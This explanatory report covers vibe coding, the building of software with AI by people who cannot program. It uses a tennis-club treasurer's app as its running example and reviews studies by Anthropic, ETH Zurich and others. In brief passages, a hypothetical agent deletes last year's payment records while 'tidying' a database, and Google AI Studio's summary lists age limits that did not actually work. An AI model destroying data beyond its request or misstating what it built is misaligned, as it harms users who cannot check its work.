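# Building software with AI without knowing how to program: understanding, oversight and responsibility

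## What it means to build software without reading the code

Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI system in ordinary language and judging the result by how it behaves, while reading little or none of the code. Code is the text, written in a programming language, that a computer follows. Until recently, anyone who wanted a new program had to write the code or find someone who could. Large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text, now write it on request. This allows non-expert builders, who have no programming training or professional experience, to make software by having an AI system write it. Professional developers, who write, maintain or review code as part of their work, use the same tools, but often differently.

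### A membership app, from request to publication

For example, the treasurer of a tennis club with 180 members might keep the membership list by hand and be tired of chasing fees. She has never programmed. She asks an online coding service for an app where members can join, update their address and see what they owe. The full fee is £40, and members aged 65 or over pay £20. Her request, or prompt, is the closest thing the project has to a specification, which is a statement of what the software must do and must never do. It leaves out what happens when someone resigns mid-season and who may see the addresses.

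The service runs a coding agent, an AI system that takes one instruction and works through many steps, planning, editing files, and running commands and tests. A few minutes later the project has dozens of files, none of which the treasurer opens. Some are for the pages members see, and others are for the database that holds names and payments. There may also be tests, which automatically check whether the program does what it should.

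She opens a preview. She enters an invented member aged 30, and the screen shows £40; she enters another aged 70, and it shows £20. The list sorts by first name, so she asks for it to sort by surname. The next version stops with a red error message. She copies the message into the chat, and the version after that works. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 266 academic and practitioner sources, describes this as a loop of intent, generation, evaluation and refinement. Of the 172 sources that dealt with workflow, 98 reported that people feed errors back into the next prompt.

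The loop suits anything that shows on a screen. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) notes that an app with a visual interface can take a person a long time to make, but its look and behaviour are easy to judge. The loop also suits people who do not yet know what they want. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) cites earlier research in which people who programmed for their own purposes tended to discover their requirements while running the program. The treasurer, for example, remembers family memberships only when she sees a form with room for one name.

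Then she presses "publish", and the app goes into production, meaning it is live, with real users and real data. The code may be the same as a minute earlier, but a bug can now do more than waste her evening. The addresses of 180 people sit behind a web page that strangers can visit, and a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone read, change or control what they should not, could expose them all. If a later update garbles the payment records, she will need a rollback, which restores a program and its data to an earlier saved state, and she may not know whether the service offers one. Nobody has done a review, an examination by a person or system other than the one that made the app. In *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, the software developer Willison (2025) advises beginners to keep to low-stakes projects, to be wary with private data, and to ask someone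 more experienced to look at anything that other people might use. By that advice, a fee calculator on her own laptop was fine, but someone more experienced needed to look at the published app.

### Where the term comes from, and its two senses

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, coined "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025. He described talking to a coding tool, accepting every change without reading it, and pasting error messages back in without comment. If a bug persisted, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. The idea was to "forget that the code even exists", and he thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". Karpathy could have read the code but chose not to, on projects where little depended on it.

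The narrow sense of the term stays close to that post. In *Vibe Coding* (2026), Fowler, a veteran writer on software design, defines it as prompting, trying the program out and prompting again without looking at the code. Willison uses it the same way. The broad sense covers almost any programming by conversation. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) quotes Meske and colleagues, who describe people and AI in "collaborative flow to co-create software artifacts through natural language dialogue". That description would fit whether or not anyone reads the code. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026) uses the term for everything from complete reliance on the model to responsible collaboration with it.

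Siddeeq and colleagues define both senses. In the minimum definition, a person expresses intent mainly in natural language, and one or more language models generate and revise the code. In the stricter one, the person also does less line-by-line review, or none, and accepts or rejects the output based mainly on its observed behaviour.

The term "vibe coding" drifted towards its broad sense partly because professionals changed how they work. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, treats November 2025 as a turning point, when new models made it feasible to tackle much harder coding problems. Many programmers have since let AI write all their code while still reviewing it and caring about its structure. Fowler prefers to call this "agentic programming", but concedes that many people call it vibe coding. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, complains that vibe coding has become a "suitcase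 term" for both weekend hacks and disciplined engineering workflows. When two forthcoming books used the phrase in their titles, one with a subtitle promising production-grade software, Willison (2025), in *Two publishers and three authors fail to understand what "vibe coding" means*, objected that the phrase excluded exactly that kind of software.

The distinction matters because studies use the term in both senses. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, counted as vibe coding whatever programmers called vibe coding. From 35 online videos they picked five for close analysis, about eight and a half hours of people thinking aloud while they built something. These people scanned the generated code quickly, tested the application and sometimes edited by hand. Sarkar and Drosos concluded that vibe coding still requires programming expertise but shifts it towards managing context, evaluating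 code rapidly and deciding when to take over manually. They had to drop a planned comparison with non-programmers because no video showed one, so their finding does not cover people like the treasurer, who has no programming expertise.

The distinction between vibe coding and professional engineering is fading even among professionals. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (May 2026), Willison admits that he no longer reviews every line his coding agents write, including production code, and that he feels guilty about it. He compares the agent to another team in a large company. He would use that team's software based on its documentation and read the code only when something went wrong. Unlike the treasurer, who can open her files but would not understand them, he can still read the code when he needs to.

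### The spreadsheet precedent

People who are not programmers have made software for decades, especially in spreadsheets. A spreadsheet formula is a small program that takes values from some cells and computes another. Researchers call people who write programs for their own use end-user programmers. *AHA! Strategies for Gaining Insights into Software Design* (2024) cites the software engineer Barry Boehm's prediction that there would be 55 million of them by 2005, at a time when, by a later estimate, there were fewer than 3 million professional programmers.

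Errors in spreadsheets are better documented than errors in AI-built software, but the most familiar figure, that 94% of spreadsheets contain errors, is weak evidence. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, traces it to 85 spreadsheets that inspectors, mostly from commercial auditing firms, examined for several days each. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) warns that such samples may over-represent spreadsheets that somebody already suspected of having errors, and that definitions of a significant error vary.

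Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009), in *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, produced a sounder estimate of the error rate. They trained auditors for about ten hours each, gave them an 11-step protocol and had them check 50 spreadsheets, most of them used by organisations in their actual work. The auditors found errors in 0.9% to 1.8% of all formula cells, depending on the definition of an error. They could not consult the people who built the spreadsheets, so they would usually miss a formula that correctly computed the wrong thing, and Powell and colleagues regard their estimate as almost certainly too low.

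Even a 1% error rate per formula makes at least one error likely in a large spreadsheet. If each of a spreadsheet's *n* distinct formulas has a probability *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 100, that is about 63%. The calculation assumes that errors occur independently and at the same rate everywhere, but Powell and colleagues found that the rate differed widely between spreadsheets. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), an audit of 25 spreadsheets from five organisations, found that many errors had little or no effect on the numbers and that devastating ones were rare, though it presents this as a hypothesis for further research.

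Panko's other finding, that builders are heavily overconfident, applies more directly to the treasurer. He attributes this to people remembering the errors they catch and not knowing how many remain. The treasurer has fixed the sorting and cleared a red error message, and both successes make the app feel checked.

### Purpose, behaviour and internal workings

"Does she understand her program?" has no single answer, because there are at least three things to understand about it.

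The treasurer understands the program's purpose better than any programmer would. She knows why the club has a reduced fee, who quarrels about it every year, and which members must never see each other's phone numbers. This knowledge of the problem the software is meant to solve is called domain expertise, and the program cannot be right without it. *Correctness is not enough* argues that a technically correct spreadsheet may still produce the wrong numbers, and that most spreadsheets have no specification to check them against. In one laboratory experiment that Panko reports, 45% of errors were errors of logic, 23% were mechanical slips such as pointing to the wrong cell, and 31% were omissions. An AI system can plausibly prevent the mechanical slips, but if the treasurer never mentions mid-season resignations, it has to guess how to handle them.

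She knows less about the program's behaviour than she thinks. She has seen what happens to a member of 30 and a member of 70. *Spreadsheet quality assurance* (Poon, Lau and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of what such a trial can miss. A company pays 5% commission on sales of $1,500 or more and 3% below that. Somebody types "greater than" in the formula where the rule needs "greater than or equal to". The result is right for everyone except a salesperson who sells exactly $1,500, for whom the spreadsheet shows $45 instead of $75, with no warning. Poon and colleagues distinguish the mistake (the slip or misunderstanding in a person's head), the fault (the wrong symbol in the formula) and the failure (the $45 that appears). With the same fault, the club's app would charge every member the correct fee except those who are exactly 65. This is a silent failure, in which the program gives a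 wrong or unsafe result without any error message.

A builder can't try every possible input, but needs to know how the program behaves in all the cases that matter. Picking those cases takes domain expertise and some imagination about how machines behave. A treasurer will readily think of the 65-year-old once somebody mentions boundaries. She is less likely to think of two committee members saving the same record at the same moment, or of a stranger changing a number in the web address to see whose details come up.

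Another kind of understanding concerns the program's internal workings, such as which file holds the fee rule, where the addresses are stored, and what the code does when a payment only partly succeeds. Willison refuses to commit production code that he could not explain exactly to somebody else. In vibe coding in the narrow sense, the builder by definition gives up this kind of understanding. Siddeeq and colleagues found 37 sources that describe the result as "cognitive debt", meaning understanding that the builder has put off while accepting code.

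The loss matters partly because reading code is a quick way to learn how a program behaves. Anyone who can read the commission formula can see what it does for every possible salesperson, including the one at $1,500, while someone who cannot read it will learn about that case only by happening to test it. So a builder who does not read the code needs some other way of learning what the program does in cases she has not tried.

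### Oversight, moral responsibility and liability

Suppose the treasurer asks the agent to tidy up the database, and it deletes last year's payment records while she is away from her computer. This raises three questions. The first is whether she had oversight, meaning that she could see what the system was doing, judge it, and correct or stop it. The second is whether she is morally responsible and deserves blame for letting the agent work on the club's only copy. The third is who, if anyone, is liable, meaning that they have a legal duty to compensate for the harm. This could be the treasurer, the club, or the company behind the service.

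Understanding, oversight and responsibility do not always go together. An employer can owe compensation for something an employee did out of sight, so liability does not require oversight. A person can also watch every step of an agent's work on a screen and understand none of it, which is hardly useful oversight. Willison says he still feels uneasy about unread code because Claude Code, the coding agent he uses, has no professional reputation to lose, unlike a human team, and cannot take accountability for what it has done.

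### What writing the code used to supply

Before AI systems wrote code, people who built software picked up some understanding of it whether they wanted to or not, because they had to get past difficulties themselves. This was true even of the amateur Gerald Weinberg describes in a classic book on programming. *Spreadsheets Grow Up* (2010) quotes his contrast between the amateur, who only wants to get past a difficulty, and the professional, who must find out why he did not understand it.

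The reduced fee shows how this worked. The treasurer asked for £20 at "65 or over" but did not say whether that meant the member's age on the day they pay, on the first of January, or at the start of the season. Anyone writing the rule by hand runs into this question, because the calculation needs a date. They may choose badly, and the spreadsheet record suggests that they often will, but they know they had to choose. A coding agent also needs a date to write the rule, but it can pick one without asking. The app works, and the treasurer may learn that there was a choice only when a member who turned 65 in March disputes a bill.

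People disagree about how much of this she needs to know. She surely needs to know some of it, since she is the only one in the story who can say what the club's rule is. If writing the code no longer makes the builder face such questions, what does?

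## Who builds software with AI, and what knowledge predicts success

Many people build software with AI as the tennis-club treasurer does, but most of the numbers come from the companies that sell the tools. Lovable, a Swedish service that turns a written description into a working app, launched in November 2024. By August 2026 people had created more than 60 million projects with it, according to the company's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026). In November Verna (2026), Lovable's head of growth, wrote in *How did Lovable grow so fast?* that people were creating 1.2 million new projects a week.

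Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) combines usage data from January 2025 to May 2026 with a user survey. About 80% of the people building on the platform described their roles as non-technical, and nearly two-thirds came from outside the technology industry. Eight in ten hoped to make money from what they built. Stan (2026), in *Lovable*, points out that these are the company's own unaudited figures. Some people in non-technical roles can also program, including some founders and designers, who are among Lovable's fastest-growing groups. A count of projects will also include many that users abandoned after one session.

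The figures for Replit, a similar but older service, are harder to interpret because it also hosts code that people write by hand. *Replit Secures $400M Series D Round at $9B Valuation* (Bowden, 2026) reports 50 million users, including students, teachers and engineers, and *Inside Replit’s New Sandbox Engine, Part 1* (Abdulhussein, 2026) reports hundreds of millions of projects. Neither figure shows how many users are non-experts. Replit's chief executive has claimed that 75% of its customers never write a line of code, though some of them may know how to.

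### Building at work

Many of these people build software for their employers. Lovable says that employees at nearly two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, use its service. In *Now you can have an agent navigate it* (Constantin, 2026), one of Lovable's founders says that employees had often found the service themselves. The figure could therefore include companies where only a few employees use it.

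The more detailed accounts are customer stories in Lovable's fundraising announcement. At Nursa, an American healthcare staffing company, the vice-president of product built a new product for nursing schools in a weekend. The company then gave more than 200 employees access to Lovable and is cancelling ten software subscriptions as teams build their own tools. At Checkr, which runs background checks, the operations team fixed a problem in its quality-checking process and can now handle ten times as many reports, according to the company's technology chief. Teams at Zendesk, which makes customer-service software, have built training tools and an app for planning products.

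Coding agents designed for engineers have also spread to non-programmers. *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (Nolan, 2026) describes people with no programming background using Claude Code to file taxes and monitor tomato plants. Microsoft, which sells a competing product, was reportedly encouraging even non-developers on its staff to try it.

These accounts are good evidence that people outside engineering departments now put software into use at work, but poor evidence of how well this goes. A company chooses its happiest customers for a funding announcement, and none of these accounts includes a failure rate or information about who reviewed the code. Lovable advertises a feature to businesses for cleaning up abandoned apps, so some customers presumably have many of them.

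### How Anthropic sorted 400,000 sessions

The largest study of what such builders need to know also comes from a company examining its own product. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. A session typically has about four rounds in which the person gives instructions and the agent acts on them. The data average fewer than two sessions per person, so they are mostly snapshots of work in progress and do not follow an app from the first request through its use in production.

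A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified each transcript, and no researcher read them. In 56% of sessions, people were mainly writing, fixing or testing code, or directing other agents. In another 17%, they were operating software, for example by publishing or configuring it. The rest were spent planning, exploring existing systems, analysing data and writing documents.

The model also listed the meaningful decisions in each session and recorded who made them. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished, while execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it.

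The club's app shows how unclear that distinction can be. The date the agent picks for working out a member's age affects who pays what, but a model reading the transcript could count that choice as execution or overlook it. Even by Anthropic's count, the agent made about 30% of the decisions about what to do.

The model rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. The rating applied only to the task at hand. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust would count as a beginner. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by stating exactly which rules a script must enforce and catching the month-end case it gets wrong.

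The model inferred occupation separately, from clues such as file names, documents and vocabulary. It could do this in about 70% of sessions. Anthropic instructed it not to treat coding as evidence of a coding job, so a lawyer who built a script to find missing clauses in contracts still counted as a lawyer.

### Expertise and "verified success"

Anthropic could not see whether anyone went on to use the software or ask people whether they were satisfied, so it again relied on the transcript. The model first classified each session by whether the person had done what they set out to do. A session counted as a "verified success" only if the model also found at least one hard sign, such as passing tests, explicit confirmation from the user, or a commit (a saved version of the code) that matched the work. The analysis left out the 7.7% of sessions with no clear goal.

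Anthropic then compared sessions of the same kind, subject and month and of similar estimated value, and separated software workers from everyone else. The table gives the adjusted results. A session "hit trouble" if the transcript contained strong evidence of failure, such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. Anthropic called a troubled session abandoned if it failed and produced no code.

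| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone except novices) |

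Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so deep mastery of the task seems to add only a little to a working grasp of it. Novices also did better than the 15% figure implies, since they got at least part of what they wanted in about three-quarters of their sessions. Many sessions that went well would have left no hard evidence, because a session doesn't count as a verified success if the user gets a working script and closes the window without comment.

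The opposite error, counting faulty software as a success, is more worrying for a builder who doesn't read code. If the treasurer types "perfect, that works", she has given explicit confirmation, even if the app charges 65-year-olds the wrong fee. Passing tests are stronger evidence, but only for the cases they cover.

The result is also partly circular, because the expertise rating and the evidence of success came from the same transcript. A person who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert for asking, and is also more likely to end the session with a passing test. A person whose session goes badly may look like a novice because Claude keeps correcting them. Comparing similar tasks does not remove this circularity, which probably makes expertise seem to matter more than it does, though it is hard to say by how much.

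The recovery figures are also hard to interpret because experts got stuck less often, and on work worth roughly twice as much as the work where novices got stuck. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the experts' problems were harder, and warns that this may explain part of the gap. But harder problems should make recovery less likely, so the experts' advantage could equally be larger than it appears.

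Users with more expertise also delegated more. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions by Claude and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this difference reflects the kind of work that experts do. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 40% over the four steps from novice to expert, whereas the raw number of actions more than doubles.

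### Does a software job help?

Occupation made less difference than expertise. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. The rates of at least partial success were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group on verified success. Managers scored slightly higher than software workers, perhaps because they are used to delegating or because they are more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for.

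Both groups improved over the seven months, evidently because the models got better, but the software workers kept their five-point lead.

Anthropic concludes from these results that domain expertise, rather than coding proficiency, makes people effective with the tool. The study supports only part of that conclusion because it did not measure coding proficiency. Scientists and people in business and finance were among the largest groups outside software, and some of them have written programs for years. Those who chose Claude Code, which began as a tool for developers, may also be more technical than their colleagues. The 29% figure is therefore not a measure of how often people with no programming training succeed.

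Anthropic's idea of expertise also covers more than domain expertise like the treasurer's. Its example of an expert request shows deep knowledge of a codebase (all the code behind a program) and its technical environment. An engineer who knows every file in a payment system and an accountant who knows every reconciliation rule can both rate as experts. Programming knowledge may therefore explain part of the effect of expertise, even though having a software job makes little difference.

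### An experiment with hidden code

*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* measured programming knowledge directly. Sverrir Thorgeirsson and two colleagues at ETH Zurich brought 100 students into a laboratory for an hour and 45 minutes each. They had preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand, which makes it harder to search the data for a favorable result.

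The students took three tests. One had 12 questions about programming concepts, written in an invented notation so that knowing a particular language gave no advantage. In another, they wrote an essay explaining a technical idea to a non-expert. The third tested general reasoning with puzzles such as letter series and rotated shapes.

They also did three vibe-coding tasks, in the narrow sense. In each, a student explored a sample app and then prompted an AI agent to reproduce it or add a feature. Eight experts helped devise two of the tasks, on course scheduling and meal planning. The third used a toy app that the researchers designed with meaningless labels so that the model could not infer its purpose. The students had no detailed specification to copy, so they had to describe what they saw in their own words. The platform let them try the agent's app but hid its code. One of the researchers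 then scored each feature without knowing whose app it was.

Programming knowledge predicted performance better than writing skill did, with a correlation of *r* = .39 compared with .29. Both correlations are moderate, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average student scored 45 out of 100, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 19 points. A student one standard deviation above average in programming knowledge would therefore be expected to score about seven points above the average (0.39 × 19). Programming knowledge and writing skill together accounted for about 21% of the variation in scores.

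General reasoning ability could explain part of both correlations. When the researchers controlled for it, the correlation for programming knowledge fell to .28 but remained statistically significant. The correlation for writing fell to .19, which could plausibly be due to chance (*p* = .066).

Since the students never saw any code, their programming knowledge must have helped in some other way. The researchers suggest that computer science teaches people to break a problem into parts and specify behaviour in a structured way, or gives them useful vocabulary. Clear description seems to matter. When an expert graded the students' prompts without seeing the apps, prompt quality correlated with performance at .48, more strongly than programming knowledge or writing skill did. Frequent use of language models did not seem to help, and the students who used them most tended to score lower.

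The Zurich paper cites a study of beginners' prompts by Lucchetti and colleagues, who found that the information in a prompt predicted success better than technical wording did. Rewording a failed prompt without adding information rarely helped. The treasurer would benefit more from adding "use the member's age on 1 January" than from learning what programmers call that kind of rule.

None of this proves that a programming course would make someone better at vibe coding, because the experiment measured existing differences between students and did not assign anyone to learn programming.

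### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Anthropic found that having a software job made little difference to success, while the Zurich experiment found that programming knowledge was the best predictor among the skills it set out to compare. Both findings can be true, partly because Anthropic looked at people's jobs and the Zurich experiment tested their knowledge. A biologist who programs every week would count as a non-software worker in Anthropic's data but would probably do well on the Zurich test.

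The Zurich tasks were also a weak test of whether domain expertise matters. Every student worked from the same sample apps, and none had, say, run a school timetable for ten years. When everyone gets the same unfamiliar problem, differences in domain knowledge can't explain much, and differences in general technical skill stand out. Claude Code users, by contrast, brought their own problems and often their own files.

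The studies also defined success differently. The Zurich students had a fixed target and lost points for every feature they left out. Anthropic used a model to assess whether people had achieved their own goals. The treasurer never thought about mid-season resignations, so the transcript of her session could look like a complete success, but a grader with a list of what a membership app needs would have marked her down.

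The models differed too. The Zurich experiment used Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, and Anthropic's sessions began that October. A more capable agent may not need such precise instructions. But the gap between software workers and others stayed steady in Anthropic's data, which gives some reason to doubt that better models make a technical background irrelevant.

These differences are large enough to explain the apparent conflict, although neither study can show that they do. Neither tested someone like the treasurer, who knows her problem thoroughly but has never studied programming. All the Zurich students had passed an introductory computer science course, and Anthropic did not know which of the people it studied had done so. The Zurich paper cites a 2025 experiment that comes closer, in which people with and without programming experience explained to a language model how to turn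 one set of data into another. The experienced group had only a modest advantage, and how people explained the task, such as by using many examples, mattered more.

Domain expertise and programming knowledge both seem to help people say what they want. Domain experts know which rules and exceptions the program needs. People with programming knowledge are more likely to notice that an instruction is incomplete. Builders without it can partly compensate by giving more examples and detail, but it is unclear how much, because neither study checked whether the finished software was safe or handled unusual cases correctly.

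### A teacher's school-trips app

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes a builder much closer to the treasurer. Cristina Mancas, a primary-school teacher in Bucharest with no software development experience, wanted an app to manage school trips. She wrote most of a long specification in Romanian and gave it to Google AI Studio, which builds apps from prompts. AI Studio produced a working web app in about seven minutes, and publishing it took about three more.

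The specification is far more detailed than the treasurer's request. It sets class sizes at 10 to 27 students, rules out two students with the same name and date of birth, and allows only members of a class to join its trips. It gives examples of schools and destinations, and lists the reports that teachers need, such as one showing who has not paid. A teacher would know these things, but the specification also states that a school's name is unique only within its town, and a town's name only within its county. Database designers think in these terms, and the teacher was already a skilled user of database apps. She had also completed an online course in Google's AI tools.

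She also had help from her co-author Christian Mancas, a database specialist, who added four technical requirements. One was to enforce "referential integrity", which means, for example, that the app cannot record a trip for a class that does not exist. He tested the design of the database, while she tested how the app behaved. The testing took more than 24 hours in total, though it was for a published study and was probably more thorough than most builders would attempt. Mancas needed only about four hours to build a comparable app himself in Microsoft Access.

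Much of the app worked. It prevented duplicate students, offered only eligible children for enrolment and displayed everything in excellent Romanian. It also had faults that a quick look would miss:

- The calendar did not allow birth dates before 2013, but a user could type in any date by hand, including one in the future.
- When somebody corrected a birth date, the student's age did not change.
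- One class could book the same trip twice on the same day.
- A class from 2025 could go on a trip in 2030, or in the year 1.
- In one table of trip totals, the headings had shifted by a column, so the figures appeared under the wrong labels.

Some of these faults broke rules stated in the specification, and others involved rules it left out. The researchers had deliberately omitted any rule against duplicate trips to see whether the AI would supply one, and it did not. They also left out the rule that a trip must take place during the class's school year, because they thought it too obvious to state.

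The case Mancas and Mancas describe shows that a non-programmer could produce a detailed specification and a largely working program, but also how much testing the program still needed. Google AI Studio's summary listed limits on students' ages among the features it had built, but somebody had to type in a date to discover that the limits did not work. Mancas and Mancas conclude that "almost anybody" can vibe code successfully, but one case cannot show that, particularly when the builder had a database specialist beside her. The case also does not show that she could have repaired the app, because they left the corrected version for a later paper.

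## How non-expert builders check what the AI made

Finding the faults in the school-trips app took long testing. A builder who doesn't read code usually follows a shorter routine of writing a prompt, running the program, looking at the result and prompting again.

### Prompt, run, look, prompt again

Sarkar and Drosos, who analysed recordings of programmers at work, split this routine into eight steps. The programmer sets a goal, prompts the model, reviews the code, accepts or rejects the changes, tests them in the application and notes what needs fixing. The programmer then either rewrites the prompt or edits the code by hand, and repeats the cycle until the program meets the goal or the goal changes. The tennis-club treasurer has to skip the review, accept changes she can't judge and fix every problem by prompting.

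Writing the prompt can expose gaps in her idea, because she has to put the fee rule into words. The agent's reply may also expose a misunderstanding, for example if it mentions members "over 65" when she meant 65 or over. But the reply can be wrong, as Google AI Studio's summary of the school-trips app was.

Running the program shows whether it starts, stops unexpectedly or displays an error message. But it can also fail silently, for example by calculating the wrong fee for 65-year-olds, without stopping or displaying an error.

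By looking at the screen, she can check whether one page, for one member, matches what she expected. This works for layout and for answers she already knows, such as the £20 fee for a 70-year-old member. It works less well for a season's total, which she would have to add up herself, and it shows her almost nothing about who else can fetch the addresses. Because she logs in as the treasurer, she may also never see what an ordinary member sees.

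When she prompts again, she learns whether the problem she complained about has gone away, but not whether the agent fixed its cause or broke something else. To find that out, she would have to recheck the fees after asking for a change to the sorting, and nothing on the screen suggests that she should.

Accepting a result that is nearly right can also cause trouble later. Sarkar and Drosos describe a programmer who asked the model for historical data in an exchange-rate app, meaning data for a range of dates. The model built a picker for a single date, which seemed good enough to the programmer. When the programmer later asked explicitly for a date range elsewhere in the app, the new code still fetched one date, probably because the model followed its earlier work. Sarkar and Drosos call this influence of earlier choices "context momentum".

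### What programmers notice at a glance

Even the skilled programmers in the recordings did not read the code line by line. They looked at the diff, which marks added lines in green and deleted lines in red, and often judged a change by its size and shape. One accepted a large set of changes within two seconds. They slowed down when something caught their eye or when they wanted to check a specific detail, such as whether the code used the right names. For example, one watched the AI build a diagram out of basic web-page elements and suspected that a ready-made library could draw it.

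Such quick judgements depend on knowing what the code should look like. The programmers also used each glance to learn the structure of the new code, which made the next change easier to judge. The treasurer could look at the green lines just as quickly, but she wouldn't know what to compare them with.

Their knowledge mattered even more when something broke. When one programmer got a blank screen, they opened the browser's developer console (a panel that lists a web page's errors) and found a specific error. The treasurer, also faced with a blank screen, could only tell the agent that it was blank. The same programmer later noticed that the app was trying to connect to the wrong database and corrected the settings by hand.

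One person in the recordings worked more like her. He was making an animated diagram and judged it mainly by eye. He refused to fix an error himself because he wanted to follow Karpathy's description of vibe coding, and he was happy to get about 80% of the way. Checking by eye was sensible for a diagram, since nearly everything that could go wrong with it was visible.

All these people were performing for an audience on YouTube or Twitch, which may have affected how much they checked. One decided to "just wing it" instead of testing part of his app, apparently to keep the video moving.

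### How 162 vibe coders describe their checking

In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) directly compared non-expert builders with people who can program. They recruited vibe coders through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed 162 questionnaires from early 2026. There were 54 people in each of three groups: non-developers, who were the non-expert builders; novices, who had done tutorials, coursework or small projects; and professionals, who had worked with code in a job or in research. The definition of vibe coding was close to the narrow sense, but professionals who said they always checked the code still counted as vibe coders.

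Non-developers agreed more strongly than professionals that vibe coding let them build software they could not have built otherwise. They were also more likely than either of the other groups to let the AI write most or all of the code with little intervention, and they gave it less context, such as data and examples. About 46% of non-developers never wrote code any other way.

Their opinions of the code, however, were much the same as those of the other groups. Typical answers in all three groups ranged from neutral to agreement on statements that AI-generated code is useful for prototypes but often flawed, is prone to errors, and can look correct while hiding deeper problems. Fawzy and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any of the six statements about code quality, or on six others about the experience of vibe coding, such as having to prompt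 several times for a usable result.

They then asked about seven checking and repair habits. The table gives each group's median (middle) answer, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Debugging means finding and fixing the cause of a fault in the code.

| Habit | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Testing or reviewing carefully before use | 4 | 4 | 4 |
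| Trusting code without fully understanding it | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Asking the AI to find or fix its own mistakes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Running the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Prompting again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Giving up on debugging because the code makes no sense to them | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Only the last two habits differed significantly. Non-developers were more likely than professionals to prompt again instead of debugging, and more likely than both other groups to give up because they could not understand the code.

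A separate question asked how often people checked AI-generated code before using it. About 45% of professionals said "always", and about 45% of novices said "often". Non-developers' answers were spread more evenly across the lower frequencies, and they were the only group in which anyone answered "never".

Fawzy and colleagues call this pattern a "perception–action gap". In their view, people of all backgrounds know that AI-generated code has problems, but how much they can do about them depends on experience.

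### How wide the gap is

The differences were small. Whether someone was a professional or a non-developer accounted for about 4.5% of the variation in answers about prompting again and about 7% of the variation in answers about giving up. So many professionals must prompt again as readily as non-developers do, and many non-developers must persist when the code confuses them. The two groups showed no clear difference in the other five habits, in planning a task before prompting, or in defining tests in advance. Fawzy and colleagues chose their sample size to detect medium-sized differences, so they could have missed smaller ones, including differences in how people judge quality.

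The evidence for the "perception" half of the gap is also fairly weak. The treasurer could agree that AI-generated code often hides problems without knowing where to look in her own app. Fawzy and colleagues did not ask about particular risks such as security vulnerabilities, and they acknowledge that people may only have picked up common warnings about AI.

The answers about habits are self-reports, and people can use the same words for very different checks. The typical person in every group said they tested or reviewed code carefully. A professional might mean reading every changed line and running a set of tests, while the treasurer might just as honestly mean entering two made-up members. Prompting again is not necessarily a bad habit, since it may be the quickest way to get a problem fixed.

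An earlier review by the same researchers, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025), collected 101 blog posts, forum discussions, articles and similar sources in which people described their own projects, and found 132 passages about checking. In 36% of these, people only checked that the code ran. In 29% they tested or edited the code by hand, in 18% they trusted it without checking, and in 10% they left the checking to the AI.

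These figures look much worse than the survey's, in which the typical respondent denied running code unchecked. Survey respondents may have overstated how much they check, but the review is biased the other way. To qualify, a source had to show behaviour such as using AI-generated code with few edits or little testing, and the researchers excluded experienced developers who kept up critical oversight. One article could also supply several passages, and some passages were comments on other people's behaviour. The review is good evidence that people skip checks and say so openly, but it can't be used to estimate how many do.

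### Practice and job title

Fawzy and colleagues also tested whether the three groups differed because of who was in them or because of how much they practised. They used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They included group membership, weekly hours of vibe coding, how long the person had been doing it, and weekly hours of coding without it.

Once the analysis accounted for these factors, group membership no longer significantly predicted prompting again, giving up or how often people checked. People who did more coding without AI tended to check more often and to prompt again less. Those who had been vibe coding for longer also prompted again less.

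The odds of checking more often rose by 15% with each step up a six-point scale of independent coding, so they were about twice as high at the top of the scale as at the bottom (1.15⁵ ≈ 2).

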